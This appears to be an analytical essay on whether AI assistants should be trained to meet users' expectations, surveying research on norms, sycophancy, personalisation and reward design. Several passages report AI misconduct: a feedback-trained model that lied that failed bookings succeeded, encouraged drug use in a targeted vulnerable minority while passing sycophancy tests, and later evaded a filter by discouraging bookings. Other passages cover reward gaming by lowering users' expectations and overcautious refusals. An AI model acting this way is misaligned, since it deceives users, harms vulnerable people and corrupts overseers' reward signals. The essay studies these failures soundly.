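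Some standards also consist of shared expectations. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a norm as behaviour that a community conventionally encourages, or whose opposite it conventionally discourages, by showing approval and disapproval. If this definition is right, nobody can work out what is acceptable in a comedy club without knowing what people there approve of. The paper cites research in which posts by drag queens wrongly received high toxicity scores because they contained words that are usually insults but were playful within that community.

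Leibo and colleagues think that chatbots often sound bland because they lack this kind of context. A chatbot usually isn't given the user's reason for asking, so its developer makes it cautious in every situation. They consider excessive refusals as much of a problem as offensive statements. However, their argument does not cover every standard, because a community's approval cannot change facts such as the date of the Korean War.

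Whether a refusal is correct can also depend on the assistant's role. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine someone telling a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This would be a reasonable limit for a maths tutor but a serious failure for a wellness app that screens people for mental health problems.

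Their model distinguishes four functions that people may expect a relationship to serve: care (helping according to need, without expecting anything in return), transaction (exchanging benefits), hierarchy (coordinating people with unequal authority) and mating (sexual and romantic bonds). In American samples, expectations about these functions predicted people's moral judgments of behaviour in human relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. The chatbot example is hypothetical, though, and a general assistant has no single role. It may act as tutor, adviser and companion within an hour, and Earp and colleagues warn that users may then not know which norms apply.

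*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a general assistant should aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant, and treat people's preferences as evidence about how to do so rather than as the target. The paper points out that much existing training already works this way, since developers typically ask human raters whether a reply is truthful or follows the instructions, not which reply they would enjoy. Leibo and colleagues similarly compare raters to jurors, who apply a rule whether or not they like the result.

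On this account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and gives the user's values more weight than a passing wish. The man with the eulogy wants and expects reassurance tonight, so the assistant should be gentle. But he presumably also wants to get his father's life right, so it should still mention the date. This version of the case for including expectations is the easiest to defend, because a mistaken expectation can't make a false reply correct. It doesn't settle what a good assistant is, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide collectively.

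### What happens when approval is the reward

The main argument against including users' expectations is that an assistant trained to please people may learn to deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book something for the user, and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

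In another setting, users told the assistant about problems such as drug use, as they might tell a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

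The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real users took part. They also tested rewards for approval, the most extreme of the four uses of expectations. Someone who only wants gentler wording could fairly reply that the experiment isn't evidence against that use. But the 2% result should still worry them, because an expectation model recognises what kind of person is writing. A developer who builds one to adjust tone and later adds a reward for approval has supplied much of what an assistant needs to target vulnerable users.

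People's approval is sometimes a reasonable guide. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. It was often largest when the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is not sycophancy.

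When the researchers' automated grader judged a user's moral or interpersonal claim invalid, Chatbot Arena's users favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Chatbot Arena's users vote on replies to their own questions, while Community Alignment's annotators judge replies for a project about diverse values. A developer may therefore be able to get better ratings by changing who the raters are and what they are asked. The researchers did not train models on these choices, so it is unknown how much the difference would change an assistant's behaviour.

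They also tested the effect of giving models more information about the user. They sent 14 models messages written to invite agreement with doubtful claims, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the messages' fictional author. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

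Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they were not open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from very open users. This comparison is rough because the messages differed, but it suggests that assistants already adjust what they say to what users seem to want to hear, including with the people who most need correcting.

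Personalisation doesn't have to make models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but found no increase in GPT 5.1. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalisation generally brought models emotionally closer to users, while its effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing. When a task called for an objective answer, personalisation did not add to the harm from ordinary sycophancy.

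*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalisation. A developer could test for the difference by sending an assistant the same question with different user profiles. Changes only in tone, examples or level of detail would be personalisation, but telling one user that a date in a eulogy is wrong and another that the same date is fine would be sycophancy.

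### Rewarding an assistant for meeting expectations

Rewarding approval is different from rewarding met expectations, because people sometimes approve of a reply they did not expect. Rewarding met expectations has its own flaw, because the assistant can earn the reward by changing what users expect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the general problem. Suppose an assistant's reward in each situation s depends on the context c, such as the user's current instruction, and the assistant maximises the total over time:

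U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

The assistant then gains by steering the user towards contexts where reward is easy to get. For example, it might persuade the user to give it simpler tasks.

An assistant can influence what users expect of it. Suppose a user expects help worth 9 out of 10, the assistant delivers 6, and the developer penalises the shortfall. The assistant can remove the penalty by improving its help to 9, or by repeatedly telling the user how hard the task is until the user expects only 6. The second is probably easier. The developer could not tell the two apart from a satisfaction survey, because performance would match expectations either way.

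Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that optimise within a context but have no preference between sequences of contexts. Such an assistant would have no reason to lower the user's expectations. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. A simpler precaution is to set the expectation used for scoring before the conversation starts, for example by surveying other users, so that the assistant can't change it.

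### Mistaken and unjust expectations

Users' expectations can be wrong. A traveller may think an assistant can see live train times when it has no connection to the internet. The assistant could meet that expectation only by inventing train times.

A user's expectation can also be unjust, even if everyone nearby shares it. A landlord might ask for help with an advertisement and expect the assistant to add a phrase that will put off foreign tenants, because other landlords in the street do the same. Leibo and colleagues state that nothing about how norms arise requires them to be fair or efficient. Earp and colleagues similarly say that their model describes what people expect of a relationship, not whether those expectations are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive circumstances. For example, a woman whose family has always dismissed her opinions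 may expect an assistant to dismiss them too.

Defenders of including users' expectations can answer that expectations should inform the standard without fully determining it. The assistant could follow local custom on jokes or forms of address and still refuse to discriminate. Leibo and colleagues propose a similar division, in which the company that provides the underlying model would be responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal limits, and communities and app developers would adapt the rest.

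That answer works well for the landlord, because many countries' laws already forbid what he wants, but less well where people disagree about which customs are unjust. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and say there is no single answer to when the company behind the model should intervene. Communities can use the model to do harm if the company overrules them too little, but overruling them too much imposes the company's values on people who never chose them. The risk of imposing values is one reason Leibo and colleagues distrust the idea of aligning AI with a single set of human values.

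### The cost of knowing the user

An assistant may need to know a lot about someone to predict what they expect. Leibo and colleagues list context that could help. Some of it is public or obvious, such as the day's news or whether the app is a search engine or a tool for writing comedy. The rest includes the user's age, gender and race, and whether they are in a library or a casino. Leibo and colleagues call these sources sensitive because they can reveal who someone is and because a model that uses them can easily learn to discriminate.

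They advise starting with the public information, which may be enough in many cases. Earp and colleagues' lonely user should get a different reply from a maths tutor than from a wellness app, and a developer can arrange that without knowing anything about the user. An assistant can also ask. The man with the eulogy can answer "Do you want me to check the facts, or just tell you how it reads?" in a few seconds, and the assistant needs no profile of him. Asking works badly when the question reveals the answer, as in "Do you want to know about the mistake in the second paragraph?"

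Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment further weakens the case for detailed profiles. If a profile makes many models more likely to agree with doubtful claims, leaving it out may protect both the user's privacy and the accuracy of the reply. The researchers suggest that developers may need to exclude profiles when a task calls for factual correction.

### Two objectives and one label

The effects of using predicted approval depend heavily on how a developer combines it with correctness. In an invented example, a woman who bakes for a school fair asks an assistant to check her label, which calls her cookies nut-free. The ingredients include marzipan, which contains almonds. An expert in food labelling has scored five possible replies for correctness from 0 to 1, and an expectation model has predicted how much the woman would approve of each. The last column is the average of the two scores.

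| Reply | Correctness | Predicted approval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the label is fine | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Praises the clear layout and doesn't mention the marzipan | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.510 |
| Suggests double-checking the ingredients, without saying why | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.800 |
| States bluntly that the label is false because marzipan contains almonds | 1 | 0.30 | 0.650 |
| Explains kindly that marzipan contains almonds and offers a nut-free substitute | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 |

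One possible objective is a weighted sum, wC + (1 − w)A, where C is correctness, A is predicted approval and w is the weight on correctness. With equal weights, the vague hint scores highest, but the woman may double-check the ingredients, see nothing she thinks of as a nut, and sell the cookies to a child with an allergy.

The developer could raise w until the kind explanation scores higher than the vague hint, which happens when 0.3w is greater than 0.35(1 − w), or w is above about 0.54. But that threshold applies only to this user. If she hated being corrected and her predicted approval of the kind explanation fell to 0.2, w would have to exceed 0.7. In general, the less correct of two replies scores higher whenever its advantage in approval, divided by its disadvantage in correctness, is greater than w / (1 − w). The users who most dislike correction are therefore the most likely to get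 the less correct reply.

A weighted sum is sometimes reasonable. If two replies differ in correctness only because one rounds 19.8 to 20, most people would happily accept the rounding for a clearer answer. But the same formula measures a rounded number and an undisclosed allergen on one scale, and a developer has to trust that the scale is right.

The other objective first discards every incorrect reply, then picks the remaining reply the user is predicted to like best. In the example, it discards the vague hint, however high its predicted approval, and picks the kind explanation (0.55) over the blunt reply (0.30). This rule implements the idea of using expectations only for wording and timing.

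The rule's weakness is the definition of "correct". Suppose the developer counts a reply as correct if it contains no false statement. Praise for the layout passes that test, since the layout is clear, and it has the highest predicted approval of the four replies that pass, so the rule would choose it. The woman would then learn nothing about the marzipan, which is a worse result than the weighted sum gave her. A usable definition has to cover what a reply leaves out as well as what it contains.

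Williams and colleagues saw something similar. To prevent harmful behaviour, they had another language model veto problematic conversations before training on the rest. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such a question contains no lie, so it is harder for a filter to catch. The vetoes reduced harmful behaviour in many cases, but none of the filters the researchers tried was clearly best. Mixing in ordinary safety training was not very effective, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

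A filter that makes few mistakes can still fail if it has to check many wrong replies. Suppose an assistant drafts 50 replies, of which 10 are flattering and wrong, and the filter catches each wrong one 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrong reply gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If users like flattery best, a rule that picks the reply they like best will choose a wrong one whenever one gets through. The harder a developer searches for replies that users will approve of, the more the result depends on the filter's rare errors.

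Developers may also loosen the definition without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus, write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small Llama model on guides for 20 such values, and on opposite guides that played each value down. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time when trained on the guides that stressed the values, and 36.93% when trained on the opposite ones. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The effects were modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce them. For 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive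 for some and negative for others. Developers can't assume that a pleasant-sounding value is harmless, but they can check by reading the guide and testing it.

One way to make the filtering rule safer is to limit how much the expectation model can change a reply. The assistant would first list what to tell the user, without seeing any prediction of approval. It would then draft several versions, and a checker would discard any that left out a point on the list. The assistant would use the expectation model only to choose among the remaining versions. The baker would get the kind explanation, because a reply that praised the layout but didn't mention the almonds would be discarded. This method would not help if the original list left out the almonds, and it would sometimes make replies longer than necessary.

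### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adds guidance on context, memory and personalisation, and drops most of the detailed advice on style. Care and faithfulness to intent give a model reasons to work out what a user wants but has not said, while honesty limits how it may act on what it infers.

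An earlier version of the Model Spec stated more precisely how far a user's unstated wishes could change the assistant's behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules against lying and sycophancy as having "user-level" authority, and the advice to point out possible misalignments as only a "guideline". Context alone could override a guideline, but a user had to ask explicitly to set aside a user-level rule. A user who only hoped for praise could therefore make the assistant gentler, but could not set aside the rule against sycophancy. Asking for a flattering speech to read at a party would set it aside, and nobody would be deceived.

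The October 2025 version said models should follow instructions except in categories that required a refusal or a "safe completion", in which the model helps only as far as it safely can. It also said they should give users the information they need to make their own decisions. Giving a partial answer while hiding what was left out is hard to reconcile with the section on capabilities and limits that OpenAI added in August 2026.

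In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what the user immediately wants, the deeper goal behind the request, and the unspoken standards that a reply should meet. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its argument rewritten. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect the user's right to make their own decisions and to care about their long-term wellbeing.

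The constitution forbids flattery and even white lies, and under it Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, but it must not hand over a weakened result and pretend it is the best it can do. In June 2026, Anthropic placed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 that were hard to reconcile with that rule, and soon withdrew them.

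Both companies therefore let expectations affect how a model interprets a request and phrases its reply, but neither makes meeting them a goal in itself. This is structurally similar to the rule that filters for correctness first. But published rules only describe what a company intends, and the company may also train on ratings that reward meeting users' expectations, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

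### Changing what users expect

A developer can also keep the assistant's replies the same and change what users expect, for example with a notice about the assistant's limits. This avoids some of the problems above, because a notice shown to everyone doesn't require a profile of each user, and users who know the limits in advance can take their questions elsewhere.

Companies already do this with household devices. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They start from the premise that a device can work exactly as its designers intended and still seem intrusive or disrespectful, and that many failures in the home are of this kind.

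The interviewees described setting expectations before launch through default settings, introductory screens and the wording of notices. After launch, they watched for signs of discomfort, including customers who went silent, and adjusted how often a device acted by itself. When a device offended people, they treated apologising and fixing the fault as separate tasks. For disclosure, a common solution was a small permanent signal, with a fuller explanation for anyone who asked. The interviews did not include the people who lived with the devices, so they do not establish whether these practices work.

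Earp and colleagues recommend that companies state which roles an assistant is meant to fill or avoid. They want the assistant to repeat this whenever a user asks for something outside its role, since few people remember what they read on an introductory screen months earlier. They also suggest regularly surveying users about how they see the assistant. If a third of a maths tutor's users had come to see it as a friend, the company would learn this before the tutor turned a lonely student away.

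Another of their suggestions, which goes further than a notice, is that a competent adult could choose in advance to let an assistant overrule them in certain situations, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. A man who gambles too much might tell his assistant on Monday to refuse any request for betting tips after ten at night. When it refuses on Friday, he may be furious, but he has no reason to be surprised, because he set the rule himself.

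The experiments described earlier give some evidence that changing expectations works. People yielded more often to a robot they expected to go first, and giving a reason for a refusal made it more acceptable, at least when refusals were rare. But explaining more of what a search agent was doing lowered satisfaction, and advice to treat a bot like a person barely affected cooperation. None of these experiments tested whether people keep cooperating with a current assistant after a correct refusal they were warned about in advance, so the evidence is encouraging but indirect.

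A notice can also be used to excuse incorrect behaviour. If a company announced that its assistant sometimes invents sources, an invented source would no longer surprise anyone, but it would still be wrong. Lowering expectations is legitimate only when the behaviour is already correct. Warnings may also discourage people who need help. Someone in distress who reads that an assistant "cannot discuss medical matters" may not ask where else to go, although the assistant could have told them.

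Notices suit behaviour that a developer can foresee, such as refusing to write in a lawyer's name or stopping before deleting files. They are much less useful for corrections, because nobody can predict which user will make which mistake. If the assistant had told the man with the eulogy at the start that it checks facts as well as style, he might have been better prepared for bad news. It would still have had to find a decent way to tell him, the night before the funeral, that the date was wrong.
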